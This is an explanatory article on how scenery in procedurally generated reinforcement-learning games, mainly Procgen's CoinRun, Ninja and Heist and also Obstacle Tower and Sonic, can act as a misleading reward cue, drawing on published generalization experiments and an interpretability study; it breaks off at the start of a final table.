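# Backgrounds, colours and visual themes as misleading reward cues in procedurally generated training environments

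## What are backgrounds, colours and themes in a level generator?

A level generator is a program that builds game levels or similar tasks by making random choices. Researchers use these generators to get a nearly endless supply of practice levels for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and reward. The generator decides where the walls, pits and enemies go. It also chooses the picture behind the action, the colour of the ground, and the drawings that represent crates and monsters. Much of this appearance has no bearing on how to play. An agent that practises on a limited number of levels can still learn to depend on it, because a sky or wall colour may happen to coincide with high reward in those levels. The agent then plays worse on levels where that coincidence doesn't hold.

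Many studies of the problem use Procgen Benchmark, a suite of 16 small video games designed at OpenAI. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced the suite to measure how quickly agents learn and how well they play levels they have not seen before.

### How a reinforcement-learning agent learns

At each step, an agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, a number that in many games is zero until something important happens. In Procgen, the observation is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and the action is one of 15 button combinations. The agent's policy assigns probabilities to actions given an observation, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

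Later rewards count for less than early ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, written γ, that lies slightly below 1. The Procgen experiments use 0.999, so a reward of 10 that arrives after 100 steps is worth 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.05, at the start. The value function is the agent's estimate of the discounted reward still to come from the present situation:

V = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

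Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. If a situation is worth 6 on average and jumping leads to 7, jumping has an advantage of 1.

The default training method for Procgen is PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an actor-critic algorithm that trains a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together. In each round of training, the agent plays 256 steps in each of many parallel copies of the game. PPO estimates each action's advantage by comparing what followed the action with what the value function had predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also updates the value function to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the discounted reward the agent collected.

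PPO differs from simpler actor-critic methods in that it puts a brake on each change of policy. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the action's advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits, and ε is 0.2 in the Procgen experiments. Once a good action has become 20% more likely than it was, making it likelier still adds nothing to the objective in that round.

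The agent observes the level as pixels, with no labels to show which belong to an enemy and which to a painted hill. It can learn the difference only from the reward.

### From a seed to a level

Here, a level is one generated instance of a game, including its layout and appearance. An integer called the seed determines the level. The seed starts a pseudo-random number generator, whose output looks random but is always the same for a given seed. The level generator uses that output to set the layout and appearance.

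CoinRun, the oldest of the Procgen games, is a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018). The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with saws, pacing enemies and chasms between them. The coin is the only source of reward. An episode (one attempt at a level) ends when the character takes the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps. To build a level, the original program first picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal chance. The difficulty controls how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. The Procgen version also randomly picks the positions of crates and the types of obstacle. In all 16 Procgen games, including CoinRun, the generator picks the background and other images too, although some games have more images to pick from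 than others.

A level's theme is the set of images, textures and colours that the program uses to draw it. The same integer, called the seed, determines both the theme and the layout. If seed 17 produces a short level with two chasms in front of a desert, the agent sees those chasms with the desert every time it plays seed 17. It sees them in front of a forest only if another seed happens to produce that combination.

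PyPI's *Procgen Benchmark* page, from which programmers install the software, documents four options that change how levels look.

| Option | Default | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| `use_backgrounds` | True | Pure black replaces the human-designed backgrounds |
| `restrict_themes` | False | Games that choose among several themes keep to a single one |
| `use_monochrome_assets` | False | Rectangles of one colour replace the human-designed images |
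| `use_generated_assets` | False | Randomly generated images replace the human-designed ones |

The developers advise combining `use_monochrome_assets` with `restrict_themes`. EnvPool, another library that offers the same games, has the same four options with the same defaults. Scenery therefore varies by default, and Procgen scores normally come from levels with full scenery.

These switches remove or simplify the scenery for a whole game, but none of them lets an experimenter put a chosen background behind a chosen layout. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *C-Procgen*, criticise a wider lack of control. They say that a level's number determines its layout and landscape but doesn't show what the level contains, and that users have to alter the source code to find out. Their modified version lets users change more than 200 settings across the 16 games. The settings they describe cover game mechanics,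 rewards, the character's abilities, the complexity of the map and details of particular games, such as the starting size of the fish in BigFish. They don't include backgrounds or themes, so an experimenter who wants to vary scenery independently of layout has to build a tool to do it.

### Training levels and the generalization gap

The standard Procgen test trains an agent on a limited set of levels, then measures it on the generator's full range. The `start_level` option sets the lowest seed in the training set, and `num_levels` sets the number of levels, with 0 meaning no limit. Each game has an easy and a hard setting. Cobbe and colleagues recommend 200 training levels and 25 million steps of play on the easy setting, and use 500 levels and 200 million steps on the hard setting. They chose 500 because agents begin to generalise to new levels at around that number.

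On the easy setting, an agent spends an average of 125,000 steps on each of its 200 training levels. On the hard setting, it spends an average of 400,000 steps on each of 500. If an attempt lasts a few hundred steps, the agent sees the same level, with the same scenery, hundreds of times or more.

The agent does not learn further at test time. The Procgen paper describes the test levels in one place as the full distribution, which includes the training levels, and in another as held-out levels. The difference doesn't matter in practice. The original CoinRun has 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion, so the chance that a randomly drawn test level is one of 500 training levels is about one in 8.6 million.

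The generalization gap is the average score on the training levels minus the average score over all the levels the generator can produce. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, give it in symbols. With J for average reward per episode and π for the policy, and with their subscripts spelled out, it is

gap = J_training(π) − J_all(π)

In an invented game, a coin is worth 10 points and nothing else scores. After training on 200 levels, an agent gets the coin on 190 of them, averaging 9.5 points. On 1,000 newly drawn levels, it gets the coin 720 times, averaging 7.2. The second average is an estimate of the agent's average over all levels, so the gap between the training levels and all levels is about 2.3 points.

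Agents can score much lower on unseen levels than on their training levels. In the 2018 study, agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels with a network design called IMPALA scored 99.16 on those levels and 80.25 on unseen ones. The gap was almost 19 points even though the goal in CoinRun is always to the right.

A small gap between training and test performance may only mean that the agent plays badly everywhere, as Cobbe and colleagues report for some of the Procgen games. A large gap can have several causes. The agent may have memorized when to jump in a particular level, learned a way of handling enemies that works only for the arrangements it has met, or come to rely on the scenery. The gap combines the effects of all these failings, so the 19-point gap in CoinRun is evidence of overfitting (fitting the training levels in ways that fail elsewhere), but not specifically of reliance on backgrounds.

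### Nuisance features and spurious correlations

A nuisance feature is a part of the image that has no effect on which action is best, such as the picture behind a CoinRun level. What counts as a nuisance depends on the rules of the game. In BigFish, a fish's colour is a nuisance because the player may eat any fish narrower than itself, whatever its colour. But an agent needs to use colour in Heist, where each lock opens only with a key of the same colour, and in Plunder, where a marker in the corner of the screen shows the colour of the ships that the player should sink.

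Song and colleagues put the distinction into a formula. Let s be the underlying state of the game, for instance the positions of all the objects in it, and let θ be the parameter that picks out a level. The image the agent receives is

φ_θ(s) = h( f(s), g_θ(s) )

The function f produces the features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the character, monsters and items. The function g_θ produces features specific to each level, such as its background and textures, and h combines the two into one image. An ideal policy would choose the same actions however g_θ changed. Because θ affects only the appearance and not the rules or layout, an agent's failure on a new θ is easy to attribute to the change in appearance. "Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning" calls this failure observational overfitting, which means overfitting to image features that are irrelevant to the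 task. Failures on a new Procgen seed are harder to explain because the seed changes both the layout and the appearance.

A feature is reward-predictive if it is statistically associated with the agent's later reward in the training data, whatever the reason for the association. A spurious correlation is an association in the training levels that has no causal basis and does not hold on new levels.

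A background can be a nuisance feature, irrelevant to choosing an action, and still predict reward. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) shows this with two levels of Ninja, a Procgen platform game that gives 10 points for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. The levels' opening screens have different background patterns and wall colours but match in everything that affects play, including the positions of the character, bombs and platform. The best action in both is to go right. But a standard agent finishes the level with the black background in 24 steps and the one with the blue background in 50. At a discount factor of 0.999, the opening screens are therefore worth about 9.76 and 9.51 points respectively, and a value function must use the scenery to predict both values correctly. Black predicts the higher return in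 this pair, but painting the blue level black would not bring its goal any closer, and a new level with a black background might take 100 steps. Two hand-picked levels don't show how often this happens. A background can also come to predict reward in other ways, for instance when it scrolls as the character advances.

Scenery can hurt an agent's learning and performance even when it doesn't predict reward. A busy or moving background may make it harder for the agent to find its own character on the screen, which slows learning. A background that never appeared in training may also disrupt a network that has not been trained on similar images. A drop in score after a change of scenery is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the agent was using the old scenery as a reward cue.

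A second group of tests uses simulated robots instead of games and adds videos and changing colours to the scenes. Raileanu and Fergus, for example, tested their method on Procgen and on simulated movement tasks from DeepMind Control with visual distractors added.

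## How can a background drawn at random predict reward?

If a generator picks the background without regard to the layout, the background carries no information about a level's length or danger across all the levels the generator can produce. But a Procgen agent normally trains on only 200 or 500 levels, and in a set that small, some backgrounds will appear more often with easy layouts by chance. The link can also be built into the game, either because the background scrolls as the character advances, so that its position on screen tracks progress, or because the generator keeps certain themes for the harder stages.

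### Coincidence in a small set of levels

Take an invented game with 50 backgrounds and 200 training levels, in which each background appears in four levels and half of all levels are short. Length matters because a short level brings the reward sooner, as in the pair of Ninja levels, and because it offers fewer chances to die. Suppose one of the backgrounds is a desert. The chance that all four desert levels are short is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, and the chance that all four are long is the same. So

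P(desert predicts length perfectly) = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8

With 50 backgrounds, about six will predict length perfectly in the training levels.

Many of the others give a weaker hint. On average, half of the backgrounds have three levels of one kind and one of the other, and three-eighths have two of each. An agent that always guessed the more common length for each background would be right on about 69% of the training levels, but only half the time on new levels.

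With 10,000 training levels, each background appears in 200 of them. The share of short levels behind a given background has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points (√(0.25/200)), compared with 25 points when each background has four levels (√(0.25/4)). Guessing whether a level is short from its background works on about 53% of the training levels, barely better than chance. A background practically never appears only with short levels.

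This arithmetic covers only the background, but a level also has a palette and a wall theme. If the game has 50 backgrounds, six wall themes and four palettes, it has 1,200 possible combinations. Of 200 training levels, about 169 will have a combination that is unique among them. For those levels, the scenery identifies the level and so predicts everything about it, including the position of the second chasm. With 10,000 training levels, only two or three would have a unique combination.

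These coincidences become a problem only when an experimenter limits the number of levels. EnvPool, for instance, sets no limit by default.

### Scenery that moves with the character

The best-known example of scrolling scenery comes from the hand-made levels of three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, which *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) turned into a test of generalisation. Each game is divided into zones with their own textures and objects. Each zone is divided into acts, which have different layouts but tend to share the zone's textures and objects. Cobbe and colleagues note that agents struggled to generalise from the few training levels available.

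Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 of these levels, rewarding them for moving forward horizontally, and tested them on 11 others. They then made saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted clouds and background textures, as well as the scoreboard and timer, which also change with progress. The researchers suggest that the clouds were highlighted because the background slides backward as the character moves forward.

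Within one level, a particular cloud appears at the left edge of the screen when the character has covered a certain distance. A network can therefore use the cloud to predict that a gap is coming and how much reward remains. In another level with the same clouds, the cloud may still indicate how far the character has come, but the ground ahead is different. A network that has learned to time a jump by the cloud will then jump in the wrong place.

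The saliency maps are evidence that the network responded to the clouds, but they don't measure how much reward the agent lost on new levels as a result. Song and colleagues report no test in which they removed or replaced the clouds. They do distinguish this case from earlier experiments in which the background changed but had little or no connection with progress.

### Themes that go with difficulty

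A generator can also build in an association between background and reward. *Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) introduced a three-dimensional game in which an agent climbs a tower determined by a seed. The agent earns 1 point for each floor it completes and, in one version of the reward, a further 0.1 for opening a door, solving a puzzle or picking up a key. Higher floors are more complex. The game has five visual themes: Ancient, Moorish, Industrial, Modern and Future.

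The paper's pictures show an early floor in the Ancient theme, a middle one in Moorish and a later one in Industrial, but its text doesn't give a rule for when themes appear. Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues (2020) report in *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* that another theme becomes available every tenth floor. Floors 0 to 9 are always Ancient, and from floor 10 Ancient and Moorish alternate at random. According to *Obstacle Tower Challenge round 2 begins today*, the announcement by the developer, Unity, version 2.0 raised the tower from 25 floors to 100 and introduced new visual styles on the higher floors, together with enemies, larger rooms and more complex layouts.

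Under these rules, Moorish walls appear only from floor 10 onward, and a difficult block-pushing puzzle also first appears on floor 10. An agent that always fails at this puzzle earns little after first seeing a Moorish wall, so its value function could learn to predict low reward from the wall alone. If an experimenter then put Moorish walls on floor 3, the prediction would be too low.

Every tower follows the same rule, so training on more towers would not weaken this association, and testing on new towers would not expose it. To do either, an experimenter has to break the rule, which version 2.0 allows through separate settings for the theme, floor layout and room contents.

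The published tests on unseen themes measure how well agents perform in unfamiliar surroundings, not whether they have learned to link a theme to reward. Juliani and colleagues trained agents on 100 towers, using the Ancient and Moorish themes, and tested them on new towers with and without the unseen Industrial theme. An agent trained with Rainbow, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, completed an average of 3.4 floors on new towers in familiar themes and 0.8 in the Industrial theme. An agent trained with PPO completed 0.8 and 0.6, so its score had little room to fall. Human volunteers also did worse in the Industrial theme, completing 9.3 floors instead of 15.6. The paper does not explain how the two training themes were spread over the floors. If the usual rule applied, the agents had seen only Ancient walls, since none of them reached floor 10. In that case, a learned link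 between theme and height can't explain their lower scores in the Industrial theme.

Pleines and colleagues removed that link from training. They limited the tower to ten floors and alternated the Ancient, Industrial and Modern themes at random, so the theme was no guide to the floor number. After three training runs on 100 towers, their agents reached an average floor of 8.66 on the training towers and about 6 on new towers in the same themes. On two themes they had never seen, Moorish and Future, they averaged 1.15 and 0.93. The average therefore fell by two to three floors on new towers, and by about five more when the theme was also new. An unfamiliar appearance can evidently reduce performance greatly even when the familiar ones were unrelated to height. Themes in this game change the shape of objects as well as their texture, so part of the drop may come from failing to recognise a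 door.

A theme assigned at random can still predict reward if the agent sees less well in it. Even with the themes shuffled, agents earned less reward in the Ancient theme. On one difficult puzzle, which requires two jumps in a row to reach a key, the trained agents succeeded 33% of the time in the Modern theme, 30% in Industrial and never in Ancient. Pleines and colleagues suggest that the key is hard to see in the Ancient theme because everything there is brownish. The agents also learned more slowly in that theme before keys came into play, so the colour of the key can't be the whole explanation.

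### Why training keeps the irrelevant part

An association in the training levels does harm only if the agent learns to use it. An agent may learn to use the clouds even when it has a good view of the character and obstacles. Song and colleagues show why with their formula for the image, h(f(s), g_θ(s)), in which the shared features f and the level's scenery g_θ both depend on the state s. In a single level, the scenery can therefore be as accurate a guide to the state as the shared features are.

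A case with one number makes this concrete. Let the state be a number s, which the agent should cancel by choosing the action −s. The agent observes two numbers, x and y. In every level x equals s, while y equals s in some levels and −s in others. So x corresponds to f, and y to g_θ. Consider the policy

action = −αx − (1 − α)y

In a training level where y = s, this gives the right action, −s, for every α. In a new level where y = −s, it gives (1 − 2α)s, which is correct only when α = 1. With α = ½ the agent does nothing, and with α = 0 it pushes in the wrong direction.

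Gradient descent, the standard method for training a network, repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. In the training level x and y are always equal, so their weights always change by the same amount. If both weights start at zero, training ends with α = ½, and the decision depends equally on x and y. If they start at different values, the difference between them stays constant. With a second training level where y = −s, only α = 1 would work in both.

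Song and colleagues study the same situation in the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem. The next state is a linear function of the present state and action, and the agent tries to keep down a cost that depends on the squares of both. The observation is a long list of numbers:

o = [ W_c s , W_θ s ]

The matrix W_c is the same in every level. W_θ is random, with the level's number as its seed. In their default setting, the first part has 100 numbers and the second has 1,000. Let P be the best policy for an agent that observes s directly. If there is only one training level, then

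K = [ αPW_cᵀ , (1 − α)PW_θᵀ ]

is an equally good policy for every α, because W_cᵀ and W_θᵀ each turn their part of the observation back into s. Only α = 1 is best over all levels.

They prove what gradient descent does in a simpler, one-step version, where the agent makes a single move and pays half the squared size of the state it ends in. Let n be the number of dimensions of the state, p the number of irrelevant dimensions and m the number of training levels. If all weights start at zero, and the irrelevant parts of the training levels don't overlap, their formula for the expected cost on a new level reduces to

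n(1 + nm/p) / (2(m + 1)²)

With n = 10 and p = 1,000, an agent that does nothing has a loss of 5. An agent trained on one level has zero loss on that level but a loss of about 1.26 on a new one. An agent trained on ten levels also has zero loss on its training levels, and its loss on a new one is about 0.05.

Random starting weights are much worse. With a standard deviation of 1, they add about 75 to the cost on a new level after training on one level, and about 50 after training on ten. Some combinations of irrelevant inputs never occur in the training levels, so gradient descent doesn't change the weights on them. Those weights keep their random starting values, which produce arbitrary actions when a new level contains those combinations.

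In the full problem, which has many steps, Song and colleagues measured a generalization gap that grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions, so quadrupling that number would about double the gap. They haven't proved this relationship, and the one-step formula doesn't show the same growth. They suspect that gradient descent reaches worse solutions in the full problem, where the error is no longer a simple bowl-shaped function of the weights.

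These are linear policies, and the relevant and irrelevant numbers always occupy separate places in the observation, but in a game, enemies move across the background and cover parts of it. When Song and colleagues added irrelevant inputs to standard simulated control tasks and trained neural networks on ten levels of each, performance on new levels improved during training in CartPole and Swimmer but not in some other tasks. They found that the size and design of the network also affect the outcome.

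They also connect their scheme to a general bound on the gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, after training on m levels,

gap ≤ Rad_m + O( √( log(1/δ) / m ) )

Rad_m measures how well policies can score high on training levels randomly marked plus and low on those marked minus. It is the best policy's success for each marking, averaged over all possible markings. If the levels differ only in scenery, a policy that ignores scenery earns the same reward on all of them, so it can't succeed at this. Rad_m then reflects how strongly the available policies can respond to scenery. This interpretation doesn't hold in CoinRun, where the levels also differ in layout.

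### When recognising a level pays

Using the scenery can bring extra reward in training when layouts differ, but not in Song and colleagues' scheme, because one policy is best for every level there. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare an agent that uses such cues to a speedrunner, a player who knows a level by heart and finishes it as fast as possible, but has to be more careful on a new one. A speedrunning agent can take a running jump because it has learned that there is nothing dangerous where it will land in that level.

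Bertran and colleagues treat a level as a fixed function from sequences of actions to states, images and rewards, so the same actions in the same level always have the same result. Under the general rules of the game, what happens next depends on the present state and the agent's action. In a limited set of levels, it also depends on which level the agent is in, and everything the agent has observed so far is evidence about that. They name two kinds of evidence, the background theme and the course of events. For example, if only one training level has two enemies before the first platform, encountering them identifies the level.

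Their proof that recognition can pay is short. Let V_train be the average value of a policy on the training levels. Then

max V_train (policies that may use the level's identity) ≥ max V_train (policies that use only the state of the game)

An agent that knows which level it is in, and what it has done so far, can predict exactly what each action will bring, so no other information could improve its choices. It never has to do worse than an agent with a general policy, because it can ignore the level's identity. Over all levels, however, the best general policy does at least as well as the policy that was best on the training levels. Both results allow for a tie, so the proof shows that recognising levels can increase reward in training, but not by how much.

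Bertran and colleagues use a gambling game to show that the difference can be large. To put numbers to their example, suppose a machine has ten buttons. One pays 1 point with probability 0.6, and the others each pay 1 point with probability 0.4. The best general policy is to keep pressing the first button, which earns an average of 0.6 per press. If a seed fixes all the outcomes in advance, the probability that at least one button is due to pay at any moment is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6⁹, or about 99.6%. An agent that has memorised the outcomes therefore earns almost 1 per press, but the same presses earn about 0.43 on a machine with a new seed.

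If the agent trains on many such machines, it has to work out which one it is playing before it can use what it remembers. If each machine has a different background, the agent can tell from the first image. Removing the backgrounds would slow this recognition but not prevent it, because the outcomes also differ between machines, and the agent could press some buttons and compare the results with its memory. Designers can't always remove the agent's memory either, because the agent needs it to play well in games where one image doesn't show everything that matters.

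The paper also gives a limit on the generalization gap. If no value exceeds C/2 in size, and an agent trains on N levels, then

expected gap ≤ √( (2C²/N) × I )

where I is the mutual information between the set of training levels and the learned policy, a measure of how much the policy reveals about the levels it came from. In CoinRun, where the reward is 10, C is 20. With 500 training levels and one nat of information (about 1.4 bits), the gap can be at most about 1.3 points. At 63 nats the limit reaches 10 points, the largest gap possible in the game, and so rules nothing out. Bertran and colleagues don't estimate I for their agents, and it would cover memorised layouts as well as memorised scenery.

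One experiment on CoinRun compared four agents trained on the same 500 levels with one trained on an unlimited supply. All of them had a memory. Of the four, one was a plain baseline, another had a penalty on large weights, and a third had both that penalty and Cutout, which covers random rectangles of the training images.

The fourth used Bertran and colleagues' method, which divides the 500 levels into ten groups and trains a separate policy for each group on top of a shared encoder and memory. The average of the ten policies plays all the levels, in training and in the test. A risky jump that succeeds in only one group of levels has little effect on that average. Performance on unseen levels was worse when each group's own policy played that group's levels during training instead.

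| Agent | Reward on training levels | Reward on unseen levels | Extra steps to the coin on training levels, against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.74 | 7.47 | – |
| Weight penalty | 9.56 | 7.49 | 1.3 |
| Weight penalty and Cutout | 9.36 | 7.99 | 3.3 |
| Average of ten policies | 9.54 | 8.23 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 | 4.7 |

The baseline scored 0.6 points higher than the agent trained on unlimited levels on the 500 training levels, but about 1.6 points lower on unseen ones. It also reached the coin an average of 4.7 steps sooner on the training levels, in episodes of 45 to 50 steps. The speedrunning theory predicts this pattern, although the time difference varied widely between levels, with a standard deviation of about 8 steps. Bertran and colleagues did not vary the backgrounds separately from the layouts, so we can't tell from their results how much of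 the baseline's advantage came from recognising scenery rather than the arrangement of enemies and platforms.

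## What shows that agents in Procgen-style games use backgrounds and colours?

When experimenters change the background of a Procgen level but keep its layout, trained agents usually score lower, and in some games they lose most of their points. This is the most direct evidence that scenery affects how agents play, but it doesn't show that they learned to associate a particular background with reward, because an unfamiliar background can disrupt play by itself. Less direct evidence comes from the gap between scores on training levels and new levels, the results of training with simpler scenery, and analysis of what a trained network responds to.

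### The gap between training levels and new levels

Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, with full scenery. In all 16 games, the agents scored higher on those levels than on the generator's full range of levels. The average score dropped from 7.1 on the training levels to 2.5 on the full range in Heist, from 9.2 to 3.7 in BigFish, and from 9.4 to 8.6 in CoinRun.

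Cobbe and colleagues produced a more extreme gap by training agents on levels in a fixed order. Every attempt started at the first level, success led to the next one, and failure ended the attempt. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. But the first level always had the same layout and scenery, and an agent could have memorized either.

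Comparing games doesn't separate the effect of backgrounds from the effect of level layouts. Some games have a more varied pool of backgrounds and images than others, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a paper about a competition that used Procgen. But the games also differ in their rules and layouts. Heist and Maze, for example, have large gaps between training and test performance, and in both games an agent could do well on a training level by remembering the route.

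### Training with a single background

If agents mainly recognised levels by their scenery, giving every level the same background should narrow the gap. The strictest test would replace every background with black, using Procgen's `use_backgrounds` option. Ko and Ok (2022) ran a similar test in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using one background picture per game. They trained PPO agents for 25 million steps on 200 levels at the easy setting and averaged the results over five runs. In some games they also fixed other parts of the theme. For example, the character in CoinRun was always beige and the walls were always dirt.

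Agents scored higher with simpler scenery. When the games used a single theme instead of the usual variety, the average score on the training levels rose from 8.63 to 12.35 in Climber, from 7.49 to 9.75 in Ninja, and from 8.55 to 8.95 in Jumper. In Heist, agents scored 9.0 with one background and 6.53 with 15. Varied scenery evidently makes these games harder to learn, whether or not it predicts reward.

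Ko and Ok also tested the single-background agents on new levels with the same background. Raileanu and Fergus trained agents with full scenery on the same number of levels, at the same difficulty and for the same amount of training, so the two sets of results can be roughly compared. The table shows how many points PPO lost on new levels, with the loss as a share of the training score in brackets.

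| Game | Full scenery (Raileanu and Fergus) | One background (Ko and Ok) |
|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 5.5 (60%) | 6.73 (48%) |
| Chaser | 0.6 (15%) | 0.95 (17%) |
| Climber | 1.3 (19%) | 1.17 (10%) |
| CoinRun | 0.8 (9%) | 0.97 (10%) |
| Dodgeball | 3.7 (70%) | 3.98 (51%) |
| FruitBot | 2.6 (9%) | 1.94 (6%) |
| Heist | 4.6 (65%) | 4.75 (54%) |
| Jumper | 2.4 (29%) | 1.59 (18%) |
| Maze | 3.6 (40%) | 2.95 (30%) |
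| Ninja | 1.4 (19%) | 1.18 (12%) |
| Plunder | 0.9 (15%) | 1.16 (16%) |

With a single background, the gap between scores on training levels and new levels is smaller in points in five games and larger in six. As a share of the training score, it is smaller in eight of the 11. Scenery may therefore contribute to the gap, but most of the gap remains when the background doesn't vary. An agent can't use a single picture to identify a level unless the game positions the picture differently in each one. With one background, agents in Heist still lost more than half their score on new levels, so most of that loss must have come from the layout.

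This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the two pairs of researchers used separate programs, and their PPO agents scored differently even under similar conditions. With full scenery, Ko and Ok's agents scored 8.63 on the training levels of Climber, while Raileanu and Fergus's scored 6.9. Second, an agent trained without varied backgrounds may learn to recognise levels from their layout instead. The gap could then stay the same even if agents had relied heavily on scenery when it was available.

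### What the CoinRun network responds to

Interpretability researchers studied the value function of a CoinRun agent using attribution, which divides a network's output among the things that produced it. They had trained the agent with PPO for about two billion steps, generating a new level for every attempt. Its network had no memory and received one image at a time. Since the coin is the only reward, the value function roughly estimated the agent's chance of getting the coin, reduced a little for delay.

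The researchers worked from a hidden layer in the middle of the network. Let a be the layer's activations for an image, a list of numbers, and let F be the rest of the network, so that the value is F(a). The contribution of each activation is

contribution = a × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

where the multiplication is item by item. The integral averages the value's sensitivity to each activation as all the activations rise together from zero to their actual levels. The contributions add up to F(a) − F(0), so they account for the whole difference between this value and the value with the layer silent.

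The researchers then grouped activations that tended to contribute together, and found the game images that activated each group most strongly. In one image they chose as an example, the four main groups corresponded to gameplay elements rather than scenery: buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a character or enemy moving right.

To check their labels, the researchers edited the network. If v is the direction in the layer that corresponds to buzzsaws, the edit removes that part of the activations before they reach the next layer:

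a′ = a − ( (a · v) / ‖v‖² ) v

In testing, each version of the agent played 10,000 levels. After the buzzsaw edit, the share of levels the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. Removing the direction for enemies moving left raised failures from those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Failures from enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

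The edits confirmed that the network used these features, but also showed that the list was incomplete. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible without editing the network, the agent failed 32.20% of levels by hitting one. The edited network did much better, so it must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. It could also have used scenery in ways that weren't on the list.

Some of the network's mistakes did involve scenery. The researchers looked for moments when the outcome of an action differed sharply from the value function's prediction, and found two cases in which the network had detected an object that wasn't there. In one, it mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall for a coin, and the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. In the other, it mistook the character, crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw, and the value fell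 from 94% to 85%. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but the researchers attributed most of the drop to the mistake. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's play. In both cases the network failed to tell an object from its surroundings, which is different from learning that a certain background goes with high reward. The agent had little chance to learn such a coincidence because it met new levels throughout its training.

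In a second network, trained on only 100 levels, value estimates instead rose smoothly as the character advanced, as if the network had memorized how many steps remained. The features behind these estimates centred on irrelevant background objects. The researchers took the contrast between the networks as support for a broader hypothesis linking varied levels to interpretable features. The second network's result is also the clearest sign from attribution that a CoinRun agent trained on few levels uses scenery to predict reward. But the editing tests were on the first network, so they don't show how far the second agent's actions depended on the background.

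Attribution can also be ambiguous when two features always occur together. In CoinRun, every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Its predictions would be the same on ordinary levels, but an attribution map would show the wall raising the value in the first case and lowering it in the second. The researchers suggest that this is why some contributions in their maps had the wrong sign. A background that always appears near the end of a level would create the same ambiguity.

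### Changing the background and keeping the layout

Ko and Ok tested their single-background agents on the 200 training levels drawn with other backgrounds from the same game, and on new levels with the training background. To find out what score was possible with the other backgrounds, they also trained separate agents on them. The table gives the average PPO scores.

| Game | Training levels and background | Training levels, new backgrounds | New levels, training background | Agents trained on the new backgrounds |
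|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 13.89 | 3.40 | 7.16 | 13.22 |
| Chaser | 5.49 | 0.91 | 4.54 | 3.04 |
| Climber | 12.31 | 1.82 | 11.14 | 9.85 |
| CoinRun | 9.61 | 5.42 | 8.64 | 7.20 |
| Dodgeball | 7.76 | 2.17 | 3.78 | 5.74 |
| FruitBot | 30.20 | 11.78 | 28.26 | 29.69 |
| Heist | 8.82 | 4.79 | 4.07 | 7.33 |
| Jumper | 8.97 | 3.30 | 7.38 | 8.67 |
| Maze | 9.75 | 6.52 | 6.80 | 8.08 |
| Ninja | 9.74 | 3.56 | 8.56 | 7.56 |
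| Plunder | 7.15 | 6.87 | 5.99 | 6.05 |

In nine of the 11 games, a new background lowered the agent's score more than a new layout did, although the difference was small in Maze. The exceptions were Heist and Plunder. In Climber, an agent scored 11.14 on levels it had never played but only 1.82 on familiar levels with new backgrounds.

The last column shows that the new backgrounds were playable. Agents trained on them scored higher there than the single-background agents did in every game except Plunder. But in all 11 games, they scored lower than the single-background agents did on their own training background, so part of the drop may come from the new backgrounds being harder to play against. In CoinRun, the single-background agents' score fell by 4.19 points when the background changed, and agents trained on the new backgrounds scored 1.78 points above that lower score.

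These losses are weak evidence that the agents had learned to treat the background as a sign of reward. Every training level had the same background, so it couldn't distinguish a promising level from a poor one. In a scrolling game, the background's position on the screen could still have indicated the character's progress, as the clouds do in *Sonic*. But Chaser and Heist show the whole level at once, so their backgrounds don't need to scroll, and agents still lost 83% of their score in Chaser and 46% in Heist. The most likely reason is that the agents' networks had never been trained with any other background.

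Agents trained with the usual variety of backgrounds provide a better test, because some backgrounds could have coincided with easy or hard levels during training. Ko and Ok trained such agents in Climber, Jumper and Ninja, whose backgrounds come from a set for platform games. They then replaced these with backgrounds from a set for top-down games.

| Game | Usual backgrounds | Backgrounds from other games | Loss | Loss after training with one background |
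|---|---|---|---|---|
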